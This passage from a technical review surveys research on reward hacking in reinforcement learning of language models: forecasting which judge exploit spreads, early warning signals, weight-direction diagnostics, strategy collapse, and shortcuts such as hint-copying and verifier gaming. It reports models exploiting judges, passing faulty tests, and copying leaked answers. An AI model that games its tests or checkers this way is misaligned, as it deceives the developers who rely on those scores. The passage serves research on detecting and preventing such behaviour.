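For example, one run had two such patterns and 256 rollouts per step. The model wrote the first 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of about 3.3 rewarded rollouts per step. It wrote the second 0.6% of the time and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. The model exploited the first pattern, even though the judge accepted the second at a higher rate.

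In the main experiment, the model exploited its judge in 12 of 36 runs. In each of those 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been correct in six of the 12 runs, and choosing it by the model's writing rate alone would have been correct in two. In six further runs, designed so that exposure and one of the two rates predicted different patterns, the prediction from exposure was correct every time.

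Halving the exposure roughly doubled the time until exploitation began, defined here as a rise of five percentage points, a much lower threshold than usual. Plain gradient ascent predicts this relationship for a rare strategy, because the strategy's logit rises at a rate proportional to its probability. Under the replicator equation, halving the starting probability would only add a fixed delay. The forecasts of timing relied on earlier runs, because exposure alone gives the order of the patterns but not the number of steps.

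Exposure is also a limited predictor because its effect depends on how hard the problems are. On easy problems, which the starting model solved about three quarters of the time, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took off. On hard problems, which it solved about a sixth of the time, an exposure of around 2 was usually enough. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO calculates advantages. When few rollouts in a group earn a reward, each rewarded rollout gets about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as on the easy problems.

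Prime Intellect's secret word, by contrast, spread even when the open task was trivial, probably because it earned extra reward on top of a perfect story. A correct answer to an easy mathematics problem already earns the full reward, so a meaningless answer cannot earn more.

In three of the six further runs, a second pattern with lower exposure but a higher acceptance rate later replaced the initial winner. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which a common shortcut leads at first and a rarer strategy with a higher reward overtakes it. Predicting which shortcut leads first is therefore not enough to predict which strategy will dominate at the end of training.

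This experiment does not refute Prediction 4, because exposure depends on the judge as well as the starting model, and Lyu and colleagues did not vary settings such as the learning rate. But with those settings fixed, two measurements made before training were very informative.

Applying this to a real training run would require measuring very small probabilities. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original version of Lyu and colleagues' model contained any of the 14 patterns they studied, and the model exploited nothing within 300 steps. The researchers had to add the patterns to its earlier training examples to make exploitation likely enough to study.

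EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate such rare probabilities without taking huge samples. It started the model's reasoning with text that encourages an exploit, measured how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low, because most exploits at that stage came from innocent-looking reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, not from the kind of reasoning the method sampled.

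The trend in the estimates was more useful. Over the first three checkpoints, it perfectly separated the exploits that later became common from those that did not. EleutherAI itself considers this test too easy, because it mostly compared models trained on examples of exploits with models trained on unrelated data. The test also used supervised training on worked examples rather than reinforcement learning.

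### Warning signs during training

A developer who can't forecast hacking in advance might still notice it coming. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for signs in the first 60 steps. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a language model as judge, and added a bonus for an irrelevant feature such as self-praise. They then measured how often that feature accompanied good work, using an odds ratio:

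odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful outputs / odds of the feature in unsuccessful outputs

If 20% of the successful outputs and 10% of the unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful outputs than in unsuccessful ones, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

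Hacking began latest in the runs with the lowest ratios. It began at step 478 in the run with a ratio of 0.53, at step 460 with a ratio of 0.57, at step 301 with a ratio of 0.86, and between steps 68 and 116 in the three runs with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. In two other runs, hacking never began. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training on good work also reinforces whatever comes with it.

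Like fitness distance correlation (FDC), the odds ratio measures whether a feature of the candidates is associated with success. But the odds ratio uses the outputs that the model produces, so it avoids Grefenstette's objection to averaging over every possible string. However, it can't be calculated until the run has started.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, questioned models at intervals during training. They used seven models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and programming tasks whose tests had three loopholes. They showed each saved copy of a model the same set of programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and what might explain any difference.

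In the main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model's answers improved before hacking became common. The model first got better at recognising correct programs, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and finally at explaining how to exploit them. Copies that scored well on these questions but rarely hacked tended to hack heavily later. By the end of training, 86% of programs passed the faulty tests but only 12% passed the full ones, down from a peak of 49%. Beigi and colleagues had to know the loopholes to score the answers, so a similar set of questions might miss an exploit that nobody had thought of.

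### The direction of weight changes

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the weights instead of the outputs. The team, which is different from SimHack's, describes the study as preliminary. It builds on Cai and colleagues' finding that the largest component of the weight change accounts for almost all of the improvement from reinforcement learning. That component also changes almost linearly during training, so Cai and colleagues could predict its later values from early checkpoints.

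A language model's weights form large tables of numbers called matrices. Subtracting a matrix's starting values from its current values gives the change from training. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits this change into components. Each component responds to one pattern in the matrix's input and pushes its output in one direction. The study compares the largest component's direction at steps 20 and 80. A similarity of 1 means the direction has stayed the same, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated.

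The experiment used a mathematics loophole from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), in which the prompt contains the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, whether the model copied it or worked it out, but copying succeeds more often on problems that the model can't reliably solve.

Without hacking, the average similarity was about 0.8 for nearly every type of matrix in the network. With hacking, it was about 0.2 lower, and below 0.1 in some of the worst-affected layers. Treated as single values, the averages correspond to turns of about 37 degrees without hacking and about 53 degrees with it.

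This is not a forecast, because the comparison between steps 20 and 80 includes the period when copying took over. Ordinary training took about 50 steps to reach a reward near 0.9 by copying. Things other than hacking may also turn the weight changes in a new direction. For example, a model that moved on from algebra to geometry might show the same drift.

Deng, Huang and colleagues used the result mainly to design trusted-direction projection, a method for delaying hacking. They first train the model briefly on worked examples without the loophole and find the directions in which it changes most. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along these trusted directions. For example, if the only trusted direction is horizontal, an update of 3 units across and 4 units up is reduced to 3 units across. With several trusted directions, the method also gives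 more weight to those in which the model changed more during the initial training.

With one trusted direction, the model did not reach the high reward from copying within 400 steps. With five or ten, it did so at about step 200. The next table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole, and includes two existing methods for stabilising training. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

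| Training method | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

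The delay is impressive, but the last column may make the versions with five and ten directions look better than they are. If the batch settings are read in the usual way, two epochs take about 190 steps, which is just before those versions start to hack. Discarding most of each update could also delay hacking just by slowing learning. Ordinary training with a lower learning rate would be a useful comparison, especially since SimHack's lower learning rate also seems to have kept hacking from starting during the run. The method also needs worked examples that are free of the loophole.

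### What these forecasts depend on

FDC and the other older diagnostics try to estimate a problem's difficulty from candidates' scores and the distances between them. SimHack learns from earlier training runs, and the direction measure compares points within a run, so it is retrospective. Exposure comes closest to the older diagnostics' aim of assessing a problem in advance, but it assesses a particular model and judge together.

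SimHack predicts when a known kind of hack will begin under new recipes that use the same problems as its reference runs. The proof that no efficient measure can predict difficulty in general does not rule this out, because SimHack's claim is much narrower. The narrower scope should make forecasting easier, but a developer who changes the problems may need new reference runs.

Deng and colleagues tested the simulator on two planted loopholes in one type of programming task, with models of at most 4 billion parameters. The direction study used one loophole in mathematics and a 3-billion-parameter model. In both cases, the researchers knew what the hack looked like. SimHack would count an unfamiliar exploit as "correct" or "anything else", depending on whether the program passed the hidden tests, so it would be fitted to mislabelled reference runs. Larger models can probably find more such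 exploits, and no published test shows whether a simulator fitted on a 0.6-billion-parameter model could predict the behaviour of a model hundreds of times larger.

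## Experiments on the narrowing of reasoning methods

Training can narrow a model's methods without any reward hacking. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks how many cookies Henry baked last year. A solver can work backwards from the final count or set up an equation. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct solutions before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it worked backwards in none of 64 attempts and used the same equation in 53 of them.

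The equation is sound, so this model lost variety without learning a shortcut. By contrast, a model that lists each train's direction instead of finding the rule, as in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, uses an unsound method. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, correct methods compete with one another even if the checker is perfect. A loss of variety is therefore not evidence that a model has learnt a shortcut.

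### Entropy and repeated attempts

The debate about narrowing began in 2025 with two measurements. One was entropy, which is high when a distribution spreads its probability widely. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while options with probabilities of 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.06 nats. Several groups, including Ganqu Cui and colleagues (2025), saw entropy fall during RLVR.

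In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), RLVR lowered the entropy of final answers in every comparison, but the entropy of individual tokens rose in some models and fell in others. Each problem has one right answer, so answer entropy has to fall as a model approaches perfect accuracy. This drop is therefore weak evidence about how many methods the model still uses.

The other measurement was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. If a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training then raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

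Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, in many models, the original overtook its trained version once both had enough attempts. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model already contains every correct line of reasoning and that RLVR only makes some of them easier to sample.

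Wen and colleagues object that pass@k also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 64% of problems right within 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted a correct answer only if a second model also judged the reasoning correct. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k but stayed clearly behind on the stricter measure. The advantage of training was much less clear on three other benchmarks.

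### Strategy collapse

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that narrowing can eventually destroy a model's accuracy. In their experiments, accuracy often rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. This happened with GRPO, with two variants, DAPO and GSPO, and with penalties for drifting from the starting model.

Huang and colleagues define strategies by how training affects rollouts, without looking at what the rollouts contain. Let U be a rollout's gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises its log-probability fastest. If training updates the model on rollout j, which has advantage A, the log-probability of rollout i changes by approximately

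η × A × (U of i · U of j)

where η is the learning rate and the dot is the usual product of two vectors. When that product is positive, reinforcing one rollout also reinforces the other. Two rollouts belong to the same strategy if their product is positive and both have nearly the same products with all the other rollouts examined. They must also have the same set of close neighbours, which ensures that no rollout belongs to two strategies. On a set of competition problems called MATH-500, the resulting groups matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

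Huang and colleagues then prove that, with high probability, training concentrates almost all of a prompt's probability on one strategy in far fewer steps than a rollout has tokens. The theorem assumes that the training and test sets are large and drawn from the same source, and that test accuracy stays above zero and below 100%. It also assumes that the rollout length in tokens is much smaller than 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and that the cube of this length is much larger than 1/η. With a learning rate of one in a million, rollouts of 1,000 tokens meet both length conditions, but rollouts of 100 tokens are too short.

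This fits the earlier result that plain gradient ascent widens the gap between two equally good strategies. But the theorem does not identify the winning strategy or guarantee that its reasoning is sound.

The argument that concentration causes the drop in accuracy is less convincing. It relies on a second theorem, which gives a minimum number of usable strategies across the test set. For N problems with at least m initial strategies each, the minimum is proportional to m × N^(accuracy − γ), where γ is an upper limit on how often attempts at one problem produce another problem's answer. With 500 problems, four strategies each, an accuracy of 70% and a negligible γ, the minimum is about 310 if the unspecified constant is 1. A model with only one reliable method per problem would have 500 strategies, which is above that minimum.

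Huang and colleagues also argue that a model loses too much entropy when it is left with only one strategy. But on another GSM8K problem, Zhou and Li's trained model was correct in 63 of 64 attempts and began 55 of them with the same addition. And a genetic algorithm that converges too early tends to stop improving, whereas these models got much worse. Some other instability may have contributed to both the narrowing and the collapse.

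### A warning index and a remedy

Full gradients take too much memory to track during training, so Huang and colleagues use v, the gradient with respect to the model's output logits. Their warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI), is

MEI = |sum of the v's|² / sum of each |v|²

calculated over the rollouts in a group. The index is 1 if the gradients are unrelated, and equals the number of rollouts if they are identical. From measurements on two models before reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues set an alarm at 1.013, using a three-standard-deviation rule. With 16 rollouts and gradients of equal length, that corresponds to an average cosine similarity of less than 0.001.

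In GRPO training, the index crosses this threshold early, before its final surge and the drop in accuracy. That leaves time to intervene, but such a sensitive threshold may be a poor guide to when the collapse will happen. The index also measures concentration, which is not always harmful. Huang and colleagues make an exception for GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, because attempts at one question easily produce the answer letter of another. The second theorem does not apply there, so the model can lose strategies without becoming less accurate.

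Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, a separate language model writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each problem, and each description starts its own group of rollouts. During training, a penalty keeps the log-probability of each method's correct rollouts growing at a similar rate, measured from its value under the original model. The penalty has no effect if all four have grown equally. If one has grown by 2 and the others have not changed, it pushes that one down and the other three up.

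The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, as average accuracy over four attempts.

| Benchmark | Before training | Best of five standard methods | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 13.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.6% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| MATH-500 | 62.5% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| GPQA | 13.7% | 45.8% | 47.9% |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gains over the best standard method were between 1.6 and 3.4 points. The largest gain in the table, 13.4 points on AIME, is less certain because AIME has only 30 problems a year and the gain amounts to 16 of 120 attempts. Still, results improved on every benchmark. Giving the standard methods the same descriptions without the penalty helped little or not at all, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the reasoning methods in balance. This is the best evidence that the loss of reasoning strategies is harmful.

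### Narrowing as overtraining

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. One success in eight rollouts suggests a p of about 1/8, so pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate probability on the solutions the model samples most.

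In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model's reasoning narrowed without the sudden drop in accuracy that Huang and colleagues observed.

A model can gain new abilities even as its average score falls. Yuan and colleagues tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a non-trivial fraction became solvable, mostly early in training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Chance can account for some of these changes, since a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

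An intervention gives stronger evidence. When Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on both difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it, by more as the number of successes increased. (GRPO would learn nothing from eight failures, but this version penalises every wrong answer without comparing it with the group, so it still makes the sampled mistakes less likely.)

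They turned this into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives most weight to unsolved problems and skips most of those the model already solves. Its pass@256 matched or beat the original model's on all four benchmarks, while GRPO's fell below. However, its pass@1 was about two points lower than GRPO's on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

A model can also start to solve a problem without learning a new method. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. At 70% per step, it succeeds in 17%. They trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success rates on the chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, at between 0.69 and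 0.96.

Practice on easy tasks can therefore help a model find long solutions, even ones it could never have sampled at the start of training. Some individual skills got worse during the same training, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that some problems became unsolvable.

### Where in a solution the narrowing happens

Zhou and Li investigated which part of a solution loses variety. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution, and all are equally sound, so any narrowing is among sound solutions. They ran training twice, once with GRPO and once with PPO, a related reinforcement learning algorithm.

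| Run and step | Success in one attempt | Problems solved in 256 attempts | Share of all valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, start | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, variety first grew as the model learnt to write valid answers, then shrank while single-attempt accuracy was still far above its early level. The same happened on problems that the model could solve at both step 50 and step 275, so variety did not shrink only because the model stopped solving some hard problems.

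The change was mostly in how solutions began. Zhou and Li took valid solutions and measured, at different points in training, how likely the model was to write each token. In the PPO run, the probability per token fell by a factor of about 90 for tokens up to the first arithmetic operation, but only 1.3 for later tokens.

The model could often still complete solutions that it no longer began on its own. Supplying only the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", raised the rate of valid solutions with that opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. Zhou and Li found 28 openings that the model used at step 50 but not in any of 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied one of these openings, the model completed a valid solution 53% of the time, about as often as at step 50.

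The ability remains in the weights, unlike a value that a genetic algorithm's population has lost, but training cannot reinforce a solution that the model never starts. This affects prediction 3, which holds that variety disappears before the sound method becomes hard to bring back. If a model stopped trying a sound method, correcting the reward might not bring the method back, even though the model could still carry it out. None of these experiments tested this by correcting a faulty reward partway through training.

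Asking the PPO-trained model for a different method hardly helped. Blending the weights of some of its later layers with those from training step 50 worked better, raising the share of valid solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy.

RLVR does not always narrow reasoning methods this much. OLMo-3 7B had two other kinds of training before RLVR, which then raised its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 51% to 61%. The entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.27 to 1.14 nats, compared with a fall from 1.06 to 0.74 in a Qwen model trained directly with RLVR. The two models differ in many ways besides their earlier training, so the comparison does not establish why OLMo-3 narrowed less.

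### Methods that a prompt can still reach

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) had more success with prompts in *The Model Knows Another Way*. They grouped Qwen2.5 models' solutions by the models' internal activity and found five general strategies that a written instruction could reliably produce. Without such an instruction, a model usually applied one of the five to any given problem.

This was a disadvantage when the usual strategy failed. On problems where the first group of rollouts contained no correct answer, prompting for the best alternative strategy solved more of them than the same number of rollouts with the usual strategy or with no instruction. The comparison overstates the benefit of switching if the best alternative is known only afterwards, but it shows that a model can fail every rollout in a group and still be able to solve the problem.

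Reinforcement learning led the model to use some strategies without prompting. It also made the instructions for other strategies stop working before the model had adopted those strategies, so a prompt that elicits a method early in training may not elicit it later.

Cui and colleagues designed a training method that tries all five strategies on each problem, runs extra rollouts where it predicts a mixture of successes and failures, and trains the unprompted model on the successes. It solved 26% of the initially unsolved problems, compared with 17% for GRPO.

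### Right answers from unsound reasoning

In Countdown, checking the final expression checks the whole solution, but most mathematics checkers verify only the final answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a checker error only if the designer wanted valid reasoning.

Even a checker of this kind may favour sound reasoning indirectly. Wen and colleagues let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. For large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

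sound: (1 − p) × (α − β) / σ

unsound: −p × (α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, sound rollouts get +1.00 on average and unsound ones get −0.43. Training should therefore favour sound reasoning whenever α is larger than β.

But β is an average, so one unusually successful kind of unsound reasoning could still spread. For example, a model that has memorized an answer can be right every time without a valid derivation.

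*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* gives some evidence that this happens. A trained 4-billion-parameter model was asked for final answers with no working. Its 64 leading candidates included the right answer for 83% of the problems where its full solution had jumped to the answer without a derivation, compared with 63% of those where the solution had other kinds of flaw. The paper considers memorisation a likely contributor, but this correlation is its only evidence.

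Few studies have measured the soundness of reasoning both before and during a training run. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to look for invalid steps in solutions that reached the correct answer. In three models that had not yet gone through the study's training, between 20% and 40% of these solutions contained an invalid step. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions with an invalid step stayed at about 30%.

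If accuracy rose from 40% to 70% and a constant 30% of correct solutions had flawed reasoning, these flawed solutions would grow from 12% to 21% of all rollouts. Solutions with sound reasoning would grow in the same proportion, from 28% to 49%. The replicator equation predicts this constant ratio for two strategies that earn equal rewards. In this run, training neither made the model settle on unsound reasoning nor removed it.

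Wen and colleagues saw more improvement when they trained Qwen2.5-32B, and the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The two studies used different models and judges. Ding and colleagues also found that many judges count trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction, as errors, so the absolute rates are uncertain.

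Results from a smaller model are more consistent with Ding and colleagues. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, inserted mistakes into worked problems and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the internal activity of OLMo-2-1B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear improvement during RLVR.

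Flawed solutions that reach the right answer may be useful early in training. Ding and colleagues found that penalising them as heavily as wrong answers slowed early progress but led to higher accuracy later. They therefore gave a reward of 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a flawed solution with the right answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. Training reinforces solutions that score above their group's average and discourages those that score below it. In a group with one flawed solution and seven wrong ones, the average is −0.875, so training reinforces the flawed solution. In a group with five sound solutions, one flawed and two wrong, the average is +0.375, so training discourages the flawed solution.

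The miracle-steps study replaced its answer-only reward with one that scores the reasoning against criteria written for each problem. Solutions with unexplained jumps fell from 175 to 50. With the new reward, the model produced at least one sound and correct solution in 1,024 attempts on 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% under the answer-only reward.

### When an unsound method spreads

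The train experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* shows a model taking up an unsound method during training. Two copies of OLMo-3 7B trained for about 500 steps, each with a different checker. One checker tested the model's rule on the original trains. The other renamed the trains first, so a list of the original names would fail but a real rule would still work.

With the first checker, the model's rules earned about the same reward before and after renaming until around step 250, but by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the second checker, the gap stayed near zero. In the first run, the reward after renaming levelled off but did not fall, so listing probably added reward on tasks where the model could not find the rule, without replacing rule-finding elsewhere. Each checker was used in only one run.

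Longer training may encourage models to pass tasks by listing the trains. On 1,000 tasks, the released OLMo-3 32B never did so, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR, did so 13 times. GPT-5-nano did so 368 times and the larger GPT-5 four times. The researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained these two models.

Some gaps in a checker do not have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports experiments that trained small coding models with tests that accepted some wrong programs. The researchers registered their main predictions in advance. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat during training, and the models still improved.

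*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) suggests why the outcomes differ. When a checker rewards a particular kind of wrong answer, the effect depends mainly on how often the model already gives that answer and how well the answer agrees with the true goal. The checker's initial error rate can predict this effect poorly. In one experiment, the checker accepted any number within a certain range around the right answer. When half of this range was removed, so that the checker accepted errors in only one direction, fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the trained models did worse. This was apparently because the one-sided reward trained them to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

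## Experiments on habits that spread alongside reward

A trait can spread during training even when the checker ignores it. Soubki and colleagues give the example of silver foxes, which the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. In late 2026, Soubki and colleagues published three experiments on whether GRPO has similar side effects, which they tracked with the Price equation.

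### A trait that cannot affect the reward

The simplest experiment uses a table of probabilities instead of a language model. There are 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and every action has a hidden quality drawn from a bell curve. The higher the quality, the more likely the action is to earn a reward. An action also has a trait if

μ + γ × quality + √(1 − γ²) × noise > 0

Here μ sets how common the trait is, and γ sets how closely it goes with quality. The reward never depends on the trait.

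Suppose γ is 0.5 and half of all actions have the trait. About 72% of actions one standard deviation above average in quality then have it, compared with 28% of those one standard deviation below. If training settled on the best action for every prompt, the share of actions with the trait would rise from 50% to about 83%, by hand calculation.

In the experiment, the trait became more common when γ was positive and less common when γ was negative, although the rewards were the same in every version. Soubki and colleagues set γ themselves, so the result is good evidence that γ caused the difference. A useless trait can spread just because good actions tend to have it, as the unhelpful 0s did in the Royal Road experiments.

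Because every probability in the table was known, the Price equation necessarily reproduced these changes exactly. For a language model, the equation's terms have to be estimated from samples of its output. When Soubki and colleagues tested such estimates on the table, those from at least 64 samples per step ended within 0.0052 of the true change in the trait's frequency. Estimates from smaller samples were off by as much as 0.0244.

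### Hints that are often right

They then trained the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control condition, each prompt included somebody's guess at the answer. The guesses were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The model earned a reward of 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, whether or not it agreed with the guess. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with eight rollouts per question.

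To measure reliance on hints, Soubki and colleagues showed the model 512 test questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint suggested another. For example, rates of 60% and 10% would give a score of 0.5. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

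| Training hints that were correct | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

There were four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. The final score was close to zero in the control group and the two conditions with the least accurate hints. Three runs per condition are too few to tell whether 75% accuracy leads to more copying than 50%. But five of the nine runs with more accurate hints ended in copying, compared with none of the other nine. If hint accuracy made no difference, this split would occur about 1.5% of the time.

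Soubki and colleagues count copying as a hitchhiker because the reward does not explicitly target it. However, copying a hint that is usually right earns reward by itself, unlike the useless trait in the table, so it is better described as a shortcut. Copying every hint would earn an average reward of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 in the three conditions where copying spread, while the control models learnt to answer 99% of the test questions correctly when there was no hint. The models that copied had therefore settled on a strategy that earned less reward than arithmetic could have, which is the kind of failure the older theory explains best.

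GRPO makes this shortcut hard to unlearn. All eight rollouts for a question see the same hint, so if they all copy it, they are all correct or all wrong and the model learns nothing. If seven copy and one does the arithmetic, that one gets an advantage of +2.65 when its answer is right and the hint is wrong, and −2.65 when its answer is wrong and the hint is right. Once copying is common, arithmetic therefore spreads only if it is more accurate than the hints.

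If a model gets 60% of its sums right when copying takes hold, hints that are right half the time would still push it towards arithmetic, but hints that are right 75% of the time would push it away before it had enough practice to do better. This resembles Stillwell's switch-bit problem. Hint accuracy doesn't explain why runs in the same condition ended differently, which may have been due to chance in early sampling. Prediction 1 implies that more rollouts per question would have helped some runs to escape copying, but the experiment used eight throughout.

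The Price estimate followed the measured changes closely. In every condition, its final average over the three runs was within 0.016 of the direct measurement.

### Features inside the network

In the last experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on the GSM8K mathematics problems for 20 updates and tracked traits in its internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, and chose 15 features by how strongly each correlated with correct answers before training. On a separate set of questions, five had correlations between 0.22 and 0.25, five between −0.34 and −0.37, and five near zero.

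Training could change only the layers after the one where the features were measured. A given text therefore always produced the same feature scores, and the average scores could change only if the model wrote different texts. This removes the transmission term from the Price equation.

The features with positive correlations generally grew stronger and those with negative correlations weaker, levelling off after three to five updates. The other five mostly stayed near their starting levels. The Price estimate and the measured change between consecutive updates had a correlation of 0.98.

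This comes close to testing prediction 6, because the correlations came from the model before training and roughly indicated which features would spread. But the experiment only included features that were active in at least 10% of outputs, so it can't show whether a rare trait would spread too. Soubki and colleagues also did not identify what the features represent, and some may have directly affected the score. For example, the checker reads the last answer in the output, so a model that goes on to invent another question can lose its reward, and training would soon suppress any feature connected with doing that.

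### Accounting for a change and forecasting one

The Price estimate uses the model from after each update, so Soubki and colleagues describe it as an accounting mechanism and not a way to forecast training. The estimate's close match to the measurements is evidence that their sampling was adequate, but not that selection for reward caused the changes.

A forecast needs a rule for how traits will change that uses only information available at the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that combines a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning with its average advantage under the reward function. A single constant, which depends on the training recipe, determines how fast behaviours change. For the reward itself, the rule is

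rate of change of average reward = constant × standard deviation of rewards within a group

This resembles Fisher's theorem, except that progress depends on the standard deviation of the rewards instead of their variance, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the rollouts pass but only 0.22 when 95% do, so progress slows as failures become rare.

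The Beam developers fitted the constant on one run, then predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, which leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. These predictions could have been wrong, whereas the Price equation is true by definition. The developers also used the predictions to design data filters and reward changes that target habits such as unnecessary formatting. Besides the starting model, their method needs the reward function and a constant for the training recipe, which fits prediction 4.

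### Why varied tasks might favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is a more worrying habit than unnecessary formatting, which is fairly harmless. A reward-seeking model represents the process that scores it and acts on what it believes that process rewards. A model can reward hack without doing this. For example, it might skip every difficult test out of habit, without considering how anyone will score it. A reward-seeker also might never cheat, if it expects honest work to score best.

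The behavioural selection model is an informal theory of how such habits arise. It deals with cognitive patterns, defined as computations within an AI that influence its actions (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). According to the theory, a pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, but its final influence also depends on how likely it was to begin with.

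*Physics of RL*, an essay from early 2026, turns this idea into a mathematical model. On each task, the average reward is

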